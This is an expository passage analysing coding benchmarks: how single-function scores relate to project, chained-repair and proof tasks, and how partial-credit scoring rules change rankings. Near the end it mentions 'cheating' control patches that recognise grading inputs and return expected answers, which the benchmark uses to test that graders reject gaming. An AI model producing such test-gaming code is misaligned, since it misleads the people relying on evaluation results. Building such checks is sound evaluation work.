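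With direct prompting, the five models scored within 8 points of each other on HumanEval, but their scores on the projects differed by up to 24 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 3 points below Qwen2.5-72B on HumanEval, a difference of five problems, but 9 points above it on the projects.

Models with similar function scores also failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, were only four problems apart on HumanEval. Human reviewers examined a sample of ten projects for each model. Of GPT-4o-mini's 34 failures, 22 were features that mostly worked but got a detail wrong, such as the response to an unusual input. None was a dead control, meaning a button or similar element on the page whose code was missing or didn't work. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 48 failures, 12 were dead controls and 20 were features that worked differently from the specification.

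### When a framework renames the function

MetaGPT lowered GPT-4o's HumanEval score from 89.0% to 45.7%. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that MetaGPT's planning stages frequently changed the function's name or signature. With GPT-4o, nearly 30% of the outputs didn't have the required name. HumanEval's tests call the function by that name, so they fail even if the code is otherwise correct.

The tests are right to fail MetaGPT's version, because HumanEval gives the function's name in the prompt and keeping it is part of the task. In a real program, changing the name would break any code that calls the function. In the earlier expense tracker example, by contrast, a hidden test required the name `convert_currency`, which the model had not been given.

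But the failure shows little about GPT-4o's ability to write the functions, since the same model scored 89.0% without MetaGPT. Restoring the required names and rerunning the tests would show how many of the functions were otherwise correct. The researchers also ran MetaGPT without adapting it to HumanEval, while its developers had adapted it for their main results, which were higher.

On the projects, MetaGPT met almost none of the requirements with any of these models. About 44% of its failures involved inconsistent code, including missing files and syntax errors, and the code often didn't follow the file structure from the planning stage. MetaGPT's product-manager stage also repeatedly rewrote or shortened the requirements. The renamed functions on HumanEval were an early sign of a problem that became much worse on larger tasks.

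Systems with similar HumanEval scores performed very differently on whole projects. Qwen2.5-Max with MetaGPT scored 82.3% on HumanEval but met only 1.7% of the project requirements. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly, had almost the same HumanEval score and met 22.4%. Frameworks don't always lower project scores. GPT-Engineer, which uses a single model and a simpler process, raised GPT-4o's project score from 46.0% to 50.8%.

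### How well function scores predict larger ones

Du and colleagues conclude that the ability to write single functions doesn't necessarily reflect the ability to write classes. WizardCoder's HumanEval score was four times SantaCoder's, but it completed only one more class out of 100. However, across the ten models with published scores on both benchmarks, HumanEval and ClassEval scores have a correlation of about 0.91 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Without GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were far ahead on both, the correlation falls to about 0.72. In 2023, HumanEval could separate strong models from weak ones, but it was a poor guide to the differences among those in the middle.

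Such a correlation can depend on a single model, as the E2EDev scores show. For the five directly prompted models, HumanEval and project scores also correlate at about 0.72, but leaving out Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model on both, reduces the correlation almost to zero. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate in either case, and neither comparison includes changes to existing repositories, such as those in SWE-bench.

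Saturation makes prediction even harder. The models in the ClassEval comparison had HumanEval scores from 6% to 85%, so even a rough relationship was easy to see. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested scored too close together on HumanEval+ to rank reliably, so their order is largely chance and can't predict which model will do better on a larger task. ClassEval may be saturating too, since the seven models in the 2025 study scored within 5 points of each other on its tasks.

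## CodeWalk: what happens when solved problems are joined

HumanEval and ClassEval differ in more than task size. CodeWalk, a method for generating benchmarks, allows a closer comparison by building large tasks from small problems with known solutions. In *CODEWALK* (2026), Fang, He and colleagues used it to make more than 1,700 tasks. Models often failed on combinations of problems that they could usually solve one at a time.

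### How CodeWalk builds a task

CodeWalk starts with a pool of "atomic problems", each with a reference solution and an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. These problems are the benchmark's units, but they aren't always functions, and in two of the four kinds of task the model writes no code.

| Kind of task | One problem | Two problems can be joined if | The model must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
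| Bug repair | A bug from an open-source project | Their fixes change the same file | A working repair |
| Proof completion | A function in the Rust language | One's output can be the other's input | Annotations that let a checker prove the program correct |
| Complexity analysis | A Python program | One's output can be the other's input | A label for how fast the running time grows |
| Clone equivalence | A pair of Java methods | One pair's output can be the other's input | A verdict on whether two programs behave identically |

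The problems form a graph, a network with a link between any two that can be joined. To build a task from N problems, CodeWalk picks one at random and keeps adding a random neighbour of those already chosen. This process doesn't use a language model, so it took little computing, at most about four hours for each of the four kinds of task.

A candidate task must then pass two checks. Every problem in it must still be unsolved in the combined program, since otherwise a "three-bug" task might contain only two bugs. The combined reference solution must also pass the test used to grade the models. Only 25% of candidate bug pairs and 11% of triples became tasks. Too few larger groups were available, so the repair results cover at most three bugs per task.

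These checks also make the tasks somewhat tamer than real maintenance, because CodeWalk discards any group of bugs whose original fixes don't work together.

### Two bugs in python-tabulate

One of the two-bug tasks comes from python-tabulate, a library that prints data as text tables. The first bug appears when a user hides a named index (a column of row labels). The library still adds the index's name to the headers, so every header moves out of line with its data. The developers' fix adds the name only when the index is visible.

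The other bug appears when a user passes `headers="firstrow"`, which tells the library to use the first row as headers, but supplies no rows. The library never replaces the string "firstrow", and a later line splits it into letters, so the empty table gets eight one-letter headers. The fix sets the headers to an empty list.

The developers fixed these bugs separately. CodeWalk goes back to a version of the project that contains both bugs and adds the tests for both. The agent receives the code, the names of the failing tests and a warning that there may be more than one bug. It doesn't receive either bug report or the number of bugs. It succeeds only if all the listed tests pass.

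Both faults are in the same function, but the fixes change different lines and neither relies on the other. One repair can interfere with another in the same file, but this isn't always likely.

### The independence baseline

As with ClassEval's methods and classes, scores would fall even if joining problems made none of them harder. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 fixed 82% of single bugs. If its success on one bug is unrelated to its success on another, it should fix both bugs in 67% of pairs (0.82 × 0.82). For N problems, each solved with probability p, this independence baseline is p to the power N, which falls quickly as N grows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a process whose steps each succeed 99% of the time. With 69 steps, it is more likely to fail than to succeed.

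The table compares this baseline with some of Fang and colleagues' results. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model.

| Task and model | One problem | Two: baseline | Two: actual | Three: baseline | Three: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 19% | 17.5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Bugs, Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 67% | 61.5% | 55% | 43.5% |
| Bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% |
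| Proofs, Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 77% | 69.6% | 68% | 57.9% |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 88% | 69.0% | 83% | 35.0% |
| Complexity, Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 41% | 60.0% | 26% | 48.8% |
| Complexity, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 47% | 65.0% | 33% | 57.5% |

Multiplying single-bug success rates accounts for nearly all of Qwen's decline on bugs. Kimi K3's shortfall on pairs could easily be chance, since each score comes from only about 200 tasks, and its larger shortfall on triples is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if its true success rate on single bugs were 98.5%, rather than the perfect score it got on 200 of them, the baseline for three bugs would be about 96%, far above the 78.6% it achieved.

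The largest gap is in the proofs, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 35% of the three-function tasks against a baseline of 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both solved none of the 100 ten-function tasks, against baselines of 54% and 28% respectively.

### Tasks that don't need every part to be right

In complexity analysis, both frontier models did better than the baseline. A model reads a chain of programs and chooses one of seven labels, such as "linear" or "quadratic", for the running time of the whole chain. It may misjudge a fast program and still choose the right label, or it may simply guess correctly. The baseline assumes that one wrong part always makes the final answer wrong, so it doesn't apply here.

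Joining programs still makes these tasks harder. If one program turns an input of size n into a list of n² items, the next program does much more work than its own label indicates. Fang and colleagues discarded chains whose answer matched the label of their slowest part, because a model could get those right without combining anything. Qwen's score fell from 53.8% on single programs to 3.8% on pairs, but almost all of its failures were timeouts with no answer, so the drop is weak evidence about whether it could combine the steps.

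In clone equivalence, a model needs to find only one difference to show that two ten-part programs differ, but it must judge all ten parts to match to conclude correctly that they are equivalent. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98.8% of the pairs that differed but only 45.8% of the equivalent pairs. Its overall score of 72.3% doesn't show this gap, and always answering "different" would have scored about 50%.

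Some scores don't fall when problems are joined, even when success seems to depend on every part. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, asked to translate Python programs into C, succeeded on 82.4% of single programs, 86.0% of joined pairs and 85.2% of joined triples. The baseline for triples is 56%. Perhaps running the joined program tested less of each part than the original tests did. On a different task, filling in missing blocks of code, the same model's score dropped from 69.5% to 17.4% when two problems were joined, against a baseline of 48%.

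### When the problems in a group are similar

The baseline also assumes that success on one problem is unrelated to success on the others in its group. Bugs from the same file may well be similarly hard, which would raise the expected score.

Suppose half of the groups contain only easy bugs, which a model always fixes, and half contain only hard bugs, each of which it fixes 64% of the time. It fixes 82% of single bugs, the same as Kimi K3. It fixes all of the easy pairs and 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the hard ones, an average of 70.5%. For triples, the average is 63%. The simple baselines, 82% squared and cubed, are 67% and 55%, so a researcher who used them would underestimate how much the model lost when the bugs were joined.

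In general, if q is a group's success rate per bug and p is the average of q across groups, the expected score on pairs is:

average of q² = p² + variance of q

The variance measures how much the groups differ, and it can't be negative. In the example it is 0.18², or about 3 percentage points, the difference between 67.2% and 70.5%.

The expected score can also be below the baseline. If every pair instead had one easy and one hard bug, the model would still fix 82% of single bugs but only 64% of pairs. If joining has no effect, 64% is the lowest possible score, because the model fails on 18% of bugs, and at most 36% of pairs fail when each of those bugs is in a different pair. The highest possible score is 82%, when the failures always come in the same pairs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same limits for any two steps that must both succeed.

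These limits provide a stronger test than the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 6% of single proofs. If joining functions did not make failures more likely, it would fail on at most 18% of three-function tasks and solve at least 82%. It solved 35%. No pattern of easy and hard groups can explain this gap, unless the functions in the chains were much harder than those in the single tasks. Kimi K3's results on bugs are slightly below their lower limits of 64% and 46%, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

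A similar problem affects claims about long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to decline even if it stays constant within each task. Telling the two explanations apart requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

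### Do the repairs interfere with each other?

Fang and colleagues call a failure an "interference error" if the model fixed each of a task's bugs separately but failed when they appeared together. These errors made up 8% of Qwen's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers conclude that combining bugs is the main cause of failure for models that can fix them individually.

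GPT-5.6 Sol's figure had to be 100%. It fixed every bug when given each on its own, so all its failures on joined tasks counted as interference. The same definition lowers the figure for weaker models. Qwen fixed 43.5% of bugs on their own, so it would have fixed both parts separately in only about 19% of pairs, and its failures on the other pairs could not count as interference.

A fairer measure would take only the groups whose bugs a model fixed separately and count how many it failed together. For pairs, the published shares imply a failure rate of roughly 35% for Qwen, 22% for Kimi K3 and 13.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This reverses the order and suggests that joining hurts the stronger models less. The exact figures are unreliable because the estimate assumes independence and applies each model's overall share to its two-bug tasks.

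Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used this fairer kind of measure outside coding. Among other two-step questions, they asked models who wrote a book, when that author was born, and then, given only the book's title, when its author was born. When GPT-4o could answer both steps, it still failed the combined question 49% of the time. o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, failed 18% of the time. These failures occurred even though the questions involved no code that one answer could damage.

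Several other things could explain the failures on joined bugs:

- **Finding the faults.** With one bug, all the failing tests have the same cause. With three, the agent must work out which tests belong together without knowing how many bugs there are. In Hariharan, Girit and colleagues' *Breakpoint* (2025), agents had to find and repair functions that the researchers had deliberately broken. OpenAI's o4-mini solved no tasks with four broken functions. Across the models tested, agents that identified a broken function went on to complete the repair in 59% to 92% of cases, so much of the difficulty was in the search.
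- **A fixed budget.** CodeWalk's agents had 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes for each repair task, regardless of the number of bugs. A run that used up its budget counted as a failure.
- **The amount of work.** Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, put several unrelated questions in one prompt and graded each answer separately. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school-level maths problems stayed at 96%, but on difficult competition problems it fell from 82% to 52%.

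Chance matters too, since a model that fixed a bug once might fail on a second attempt. A better test would give agents the same bugs in unrelated files, with the same budget and equally mixed test results. If they did just as badly, shared files would not be the problem.

CodeWalk also can't detect some real interference. It runs only the fail-to-pass tests, so a repair that fixes all three bugs but breaks another feature still counts as a success.

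### New work at the joins

The proof tasks give clearer evidence that a chain of functions can require something that the functions do not require separately. To prove a function correct, a model writes a contract, which states what the function requires of its input and what it guarantees about its output. In a chain, each contract must also guarantee whatever the next function requires.

In the expense tracker from earlier, suppose the converter accepts only amounts of zero or more. A proof about the parser alone might never mention negative amounts. Once the converter uses the parser's output, the proof of the combined program fails unless the parser's contract rules out negative amounts. This can happen even when the parser's code is correct, because its contract doesn't guarantee what the converter requires.

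Among the GPT-5.6 Sol proofs that the checker rejected, 55% of those for two-function tasks and 70% of those for three-function tasks had errors both in the code that connects the functions and elsewhere in the program. All of these attempts had used up their ten rounds of corrections, so more rounds might have fixed some. On the ten-function tasks, the checker accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs, but every one omitted part of the required specification and so proved something simpler than the task.

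*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Models produced valid proofs for over 58% of tasks on earlier single-function benchmarks. On chains of two to five functions, the best model succeeded on only 2%, even with eight attempts at each. But the single functions came from different benchmarks and were probably easier. In the 2025 version of the paper, a typical chained program needed seven loop invariants (statements that must remain true each time a loop repeats), while programs in one of the earlier benchmarks averaged two annotations.

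### ChainSWE: building on earlier repairs

In CodeWalk's repair tasks, all the bugs are present at once. Developers more often fix one bug, then another in the code they have just changed. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of sequential repair with 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains are three bugs long. The agent receives a description of each bug in turn, so it doesn't have to work out how many there are.

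The researchers ran each chain in different ways. In one, they applied the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs before the agent began the next. In another, a fresh agent had to continue from the code that the previous agent had left. The averages for GPT-5.5 were:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
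| Agent's earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The first bug serves as a control because the starting code is the same in both cases, and the scores are within about a point of each other. GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs when it started from the developers' code, so those bugs were not harder in themselves. This is stronger evidence than CodeWalk's that earlier work can make later problems harder. Across all seven models, the share of bugs fixed fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs barely changed the average.

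Jin and colleagues describe two ways an early repair can cause later failures. In a chain from the amaranth project, the developers' fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three others. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In a chain from the medical-imaging project MONAI, the agent changed only the two files mentioned in the bug report, while the developers had changed five. A later test relied on the missing changes and failed, even though the agent had edited its target file correctly.

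In the agent's standard set-up, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were "chain errors", where the agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own. Among the chain errors that the researchers could trace to a particular file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

Some of these early repairs may have been good. The MONAI developers' extra changes prepared the code for later work, and the first bug report may not have called for them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a later test can depend on requirements that no agent could have inferred from an earlier report. A chain error can therefore mean that the agent damaged the project, or only that its solution differed from the one the developers chose.

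ChainSWE also shows why comparing results with the independence baseline isn't enough to detect interference. When each repair started from the developers' code, GPT-5.5 in its standard set-up fixed 69.1% of bugs and completed 26% of chains, below the baseline of 33%, even though its repairs could not have interfered with one another. When it worked from its own code, its earlier repairs did affect later ones, yet it fixed 49.0% of bugs and completed 23% of chains, above the baseline of 12%.

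The selection of chains may explain the low result. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of its bugs. This rule removes chains in which every bug is hard but keeps those with a single hard one. If every chain had two easy bugs and one impossible one, a model would fix 67% of the bugs and complete no chains. The high result probably occurs because failures cluster once the bugs share a codebase. A bad early repair causes several later ones in the same chain to fail.

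### What a unit score can predict

A model's score on single problems sets useful limits on its score for larger tasks when the single-problem score is close to 100%, the tasks have few parts, and joining the parts creates no new work. A model that solves 99% of the parts should then complete between 97% and 99% of three-part tasks. A model that solves 82% of the parts could complete anywhere from 0% to 82% of ten-part tasks.

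Multiplying the success rates for individual functions can explain some large drops on joined tasks. In Fu, Guan and colleagues' *CoreCodeBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completed 67% of single functions but only 18% of tasks that joined an average of 3.85 functions. Multiplication predicts about 22%, so it can account for most of the drop. GPT-5.2 fell from 58% to 4%, below the roughly 12% that multiplication predicts.

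The same benchmark has ten tasks that each join two bugs, and none of the nine models solved any of them. Gemini 3 Pro had fixed 79% of the same bugs separately, which would suggest about six successes. The gap suggests that joining the bugs caused the failures, but the sample is small and the tasks themselves may be flawed.

Scores that allow several attempts are harder to combine. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@2, the chance of solving a problem at least once in two attempts, is 75% for each, and multiplying gives 56%. But if it must solve both in the same attempt, it has a 25% chance each time and a 44% chance over two attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that multiplying such scores always overestimates the chance of solving both in the same attempt when the attempts are independent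 and neither problem is certain to be solved or impossible.

Unit scores don't reliably predict how models rank on joined tasks either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3 on single proofs (94.0% vs. 87.9%) but lower on three-function proofs (35.0% vs. 57.9%).

A gain in a model's unit score doesn't necessarily carry over to larger tasks. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful repairs of single bugs, which raised its success rate on new single bugs from 44.6% to 63.4%. Its rate on pairs rose from 18.3% to 42.7%, close to the 40% expected from its new single-bug rate. On triples it rose only from 7.4% to 8.7%, well below the expected 25%. The evaluation used only 53 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Adding pairs and triples to the training raised the rate on triples to 12.5%, still less than half of what would be expected from the model's improved single-bug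 rate.

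## SciCode, PaperBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE: turning part results into one score

In CodeWalk's repair tasks, an agent that fixes two of three bugs gets the same score as one that fixes none. Other benchmarks would give the first agent partial credit. Benchmarks can calculate partial credit in several ways, and the choice of method can determine which model ranks first.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose two models attempt three tasks based on the expense tracker: adding yen, adding a spreadsheet export, and writing the whole program from nothing.

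| Task | Tests | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add yen | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Add spreadsheet export | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Write the tracker | 16 | 4 | 14 |

Some rules also need weights. On each of the two small tasks, model B passes the test that checks the amounts, which carries 80% of the weight, and fails the test that checks the layout, which carries 20%. The tracker's 16 tests have equal weights, but one is mandatory. It checks that the program does not change the user's expense file. Model A passes that test and model B fails it.

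In the formulas, T is the number of tasks, n is the number of tests for a task, and c is how many of them the model passes. A task's weighted score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the weights w add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | (number of tasks where c = n) ÷ T | 66.7% | 0% |
| Mean over parts | (sum of c) ÷ (sum of n) | 40% | 80% |
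| Mean over tasks | (sum of c/n) ÷ T | 75% | 62.5% |
| Weighted sum | (sum of s) ÷ T | 75% | 82.5% |
| Weighted sum with mandatory conditions | As above, but s = 0 if a mandatory test fails | 75% | 53.3% |

The lead changes with every row, because each rule assumes something different about the value of unfinished work.

All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for an unfinished task. The mean over parts gives every test equal weight, so the tracker, with 16 of the 20 tests, accounts for 80% of the score. If the benchmark's makers split each of those 16 tests in two, the tracker would account for 89%, even though the task had not changed. The mean over tasks avoids this by giving each task a third of the score, but one yen test then counts as much as eight tracker tests.

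A weighted sum lets the makers decide which parts matter most. But it assumes that the values of the parts add up, so work with a serious fault can score well, as it can with a test pass rate. Mandatory conditions remove some or all of the credit when something essential fails, either by setting the task's score to zero or, less severely, by capping it. With a cap of 50%, model B would average 70%, still behind model A.

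### SciCode: steps and whole problems

SciCode has two official scores, one for sub-problems and one for whole problems. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SciCode*, collected 80 research problems in physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences, mostly from scripts that scientists used in their own work. The scientists split each problem into sub-problems, with a median of three and a maximum of 15. Each sub-problem asks for one Python function and gives its name, inputs and outputs, much as HumanEval does. Later functions can use earlier ones, and together the functions solve the main problem.

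SciCode's sub-problem score is the share of all the functions that pass their tests. A main problem counts as solved only if every function passes and the combined program does too. In 2024, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the sub-problems but only 4.6% of the main problems, or three out of 65. When the researchers supplied background text explaining the science, its scores rose to 35.4% and 12.3%.

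In those tests, the model built on its own earlier functions. SciCode also allows a version in which the model receives the reference solutions to the earlier steps, similar to ChainSWE's use of the developers' own fixes. Suppose a model gets the second of five steps wrong, and the last three depend on it. It may pass only one step if it builds on its own code, but it could pass four if it receives correct earlier code. It fails the whole problem either way, so supplying the reference solutions can raise the sub-problem score a lot while barely changing the whole-problem score.

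Tian and colleagues plotted three models' success against the number of correct earlier steps in the prompt. Success generally rose, then fell after nine steps, possibly because the prompts had become too long. But a problem's eighth step is a different task from its first, so the rise doesn't show how much the correct code helped.

Many of the low SciCode scores reflected errors in the benchmark. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could cause a correct solution to fail. In one problem, a matrix calculation has two valid sign conventions. The prompt didn't specify which to use, but the tests accepted only one. Most of the defects were hard to spot without specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

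Under all-or-nothing scoring, one faulty sub-problem is enough to make a model fail the whole main problem, so the defects affected 54% of the sub-problems but 91% of the main problems. Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark, dropped one problem that had no unique answer, and ran 12 models on both versions. Sub-problem scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and main-problem scores rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

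| Model | Version of SciCode | Background text | Sub-problems | Whole problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | No | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | Yes | 58.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | Yes | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | No | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Corrected | No | 80.5% | 51.6% |

The last two rows show how models with similar sub-problem scores can differ on whole problems. GPT-5.5 failed about 50 sub-problems across 22 main problems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash failed about 56 across 31. All-or-nothing scoring favours a model whose mistakes cluster in a few tasks. These are single runs, so another run might narrow the gap.

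The two scores also produced different rankings on the original benchmark. Kimi K3 came first on sub-problems and sixth on whole problems, while Seed 2.1 Pro came eighth on sub-problems and first on whole problems. Seed solved only three more of the 64 whole problems than Kimi, a difference that could easily be chance.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs the best-known SciCode leaderboard, which reports the sub-problem score. Epoch AI, a research group, republishes the results. According to Hu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 led this leaderboard in July 2026 with 60%. Princeton University's *SciCode* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models, has a top score of 9.23%. This is exactly six out of 65 problems, so the Princeton leaderboard evidently counts whole problems.

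Part of the gap between the two leaderboards comes from Princeton's older models and different set-up, but the scoring rule alone makes a large difference. In Hu and colleagues' run of the original benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 60.3% on sub-problems and 21.9% on whole problems. Background text also affects scores. Berkeley Lab supplies it to give small models a better chance, according to the lab's *About SciCode*, but Tian and colleagues' standard version leaves it out.

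Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode from its main index in October 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A month earlier, the company had raised the benchmark's grading time limit from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code was failing.

### PaperBench: a tree of weighted criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers. An agent receives the paper but may not look at its authors' code. It must write the software itself, along with a script that runs the experiments. The researchers then run the script on a clean machine. No agent completed a replication, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every agent zero.

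PaperBench has a rubric for each paper in the form of a tree. The root is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest are pass-or-fail criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. A language model judges each of the 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. Every requirement above them, including the root, receives the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

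Here is an invented branch for one experiment:

| Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method | 2 | 75% |
| – It builds the model correctly | 3 | Pass |
| – It prepares the training data correctly | 1 | Fail |
| The experiment runs | 1 | Pass |
| The results match the paper's | 1 | Fail |

The first requirement scores (3 × 100% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 75%. The whole branch then scores (2 × 75% + 1 × 100% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 62.5%.

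The tree is equivalent to a weighted sum. Building the model correctly is worth three-quarters of the first requirement, which is worth half of the branch, so it contributes 37.5%. Running the experiment contributes another 25%. The agent therefore earns 62.5% of the branch's credit even though it failed to reproduce the experiment's results.

PaperBench uses the same three kinds of criteria: writing the code, running it and matching the results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results would be enough to show a successful replication, but they included the other two kinds so that scores could rise gradually as agents improved.

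As a result, most of the early scores came from writing code, the easiest part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main experiment, scored 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on writing code, 1.8% on running it and 0.7% on matching results. OpenAI's o1, run with a harness that made it keep working until time ran out, scored 24.4% overall but 0.0% on matching results. Someone who saw only the overall score might think that o1 had reproduced about a quarter of the findings.

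These models are long out of date, but human experts showed a similar pattern. Starace and colleagues asked people with doctoral training in machine learning to replicate three papers, and took the best of three attempts at each. Those attempts scored 72.4% on writing code and 8.9% on matching results.

The judge was also least reliable on the code criteria, where the models earned most of their credit. Measured against human graders' decisions, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for writing code and 0.94 for matching results.

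### Who sets the weights

For PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the original paper's authors checked it. The weights reflect how important a requirement is compared with its neighbours, not how hard it is to meet. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics would have been equally valid. In the invented branch, raising the weight of matching the results from 1 to 3 would lower the agent's score from 62.5% to 41.7% for the same work.

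PaperBench averages over papers, so the number of criteria in a paper's rubric doesn't distort the overall score. One paper has 1,963 criteria, or 24% of the total, because its rubric lists so many separate experimental runs. That paper makes up a twentieth of the overall score, whereas it would make up almost a quarter if PaperBench averaged over criteria.

Language models have begun to write rubrics and set their weights. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that models could not yet write a reliable rubric unaided. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, an agent explores a repository and then writes the criteria and weights for judging a proposed change. Whoever chooses the weights, recalculating the scores with equal weights is a simple check. If the ranking changes, it depends on a judgement about what matters as well as on the models' performance.

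### ExpertCrowd-SWE: weights with mandatory conditions

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked experienced engineers to write 100 change requests for codebases they knew well. The engineer who wrote each request also wrote its reference solution and grader. The median request is 148 words long, the median reference solution changes 471 lines, and the median grader has ten weighted criteria. Automatic checks carry nearly all of the weight, and most of them test the software through its public interface.

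The graders use two kinds of mandatory condition. A "blocker" is an essential requirement, and failing it caps the score, for example at 60%. A "gate" is a condition with no weight of its own, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched, and failing it sets the score to zero. For one attempt:

- score = 0, if any gate fails
- score = the weighted sum or the cap, whichever is lower, if a blocker fails
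- score = the weighted sum, otherwise

An attempt whose criteria add up to 85% would fall to 60% if it failed a blocker and to zero if it failed a gate. An attempt at 40% would keep its score after failing the same blocker, because it was already below the 60% cap. This helps explain why these conditions lowered the strongest models' scores the most. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra lost 2.9, but the ranking did not change.

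Vrdoljak and colleagues also tested the graders on code whose correct mark they already knew. The reference solution had to score 100%, while the untouched repository and a change that only added comments had to score zero. Many tasks have further "control patches":

- 35 tasks have a different valid solution, which the grader must accept. This can expose overly strict tests.
- 30 have a cheating solution, which must fail. One type recognises the inputs used for grading and returns the expected answers.
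- 42 have a lazy solution, which must score low.

These checks cover both kinds of grading error, but not for every task. The other 65 tasks have no alternative solution, so the checks don't show that their graders would accept correct code written by anyone except the author. If a model earned full credit on one of these tasks, that would provide the evidence for that task.

Seven models made five scored attempts at each task, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid attempt at one of them.

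| Model | Mean score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
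| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 completed 47 of the 100 tasks at least once, so it must have completed at least 27 of those 80 at least once. The figure of 80 therefore reflects inconsistency as well as difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that frontier models found hard, so the scores don't show how often the models would succeed on ordinary requests.

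Which of the two leading models ranks first depends on the measure. Opus 5.5 has the higher mean score, although its 3.6-point lead is within the margin of error. It also completed more tasks at least once, but Astra had more tasks that it completed on every attempt. As with pass@k on HumanEval, which model is more useful depends on whether someone can check several attempts.

Opus's lead may also depend on how the benchmark treats attempts that reach the limit on steps or output. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran these attempts, 27 for Opus and none for Astra. If all 27 had counted as zero, Opus would have averaged about 64%, level with Astra. This is close to the worst case, because some of those attempts would probably have earned partial credit.

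### The argument over partial credit

Partial credit provides more information about how models perform on hard tasks. The four lowest-ranked models in ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, or about 5 to 19 attempts each, so all-or-nothing scoring would barely separate them. With partial credit, their mean scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini's lead over the other three is too large to be explained by chance.

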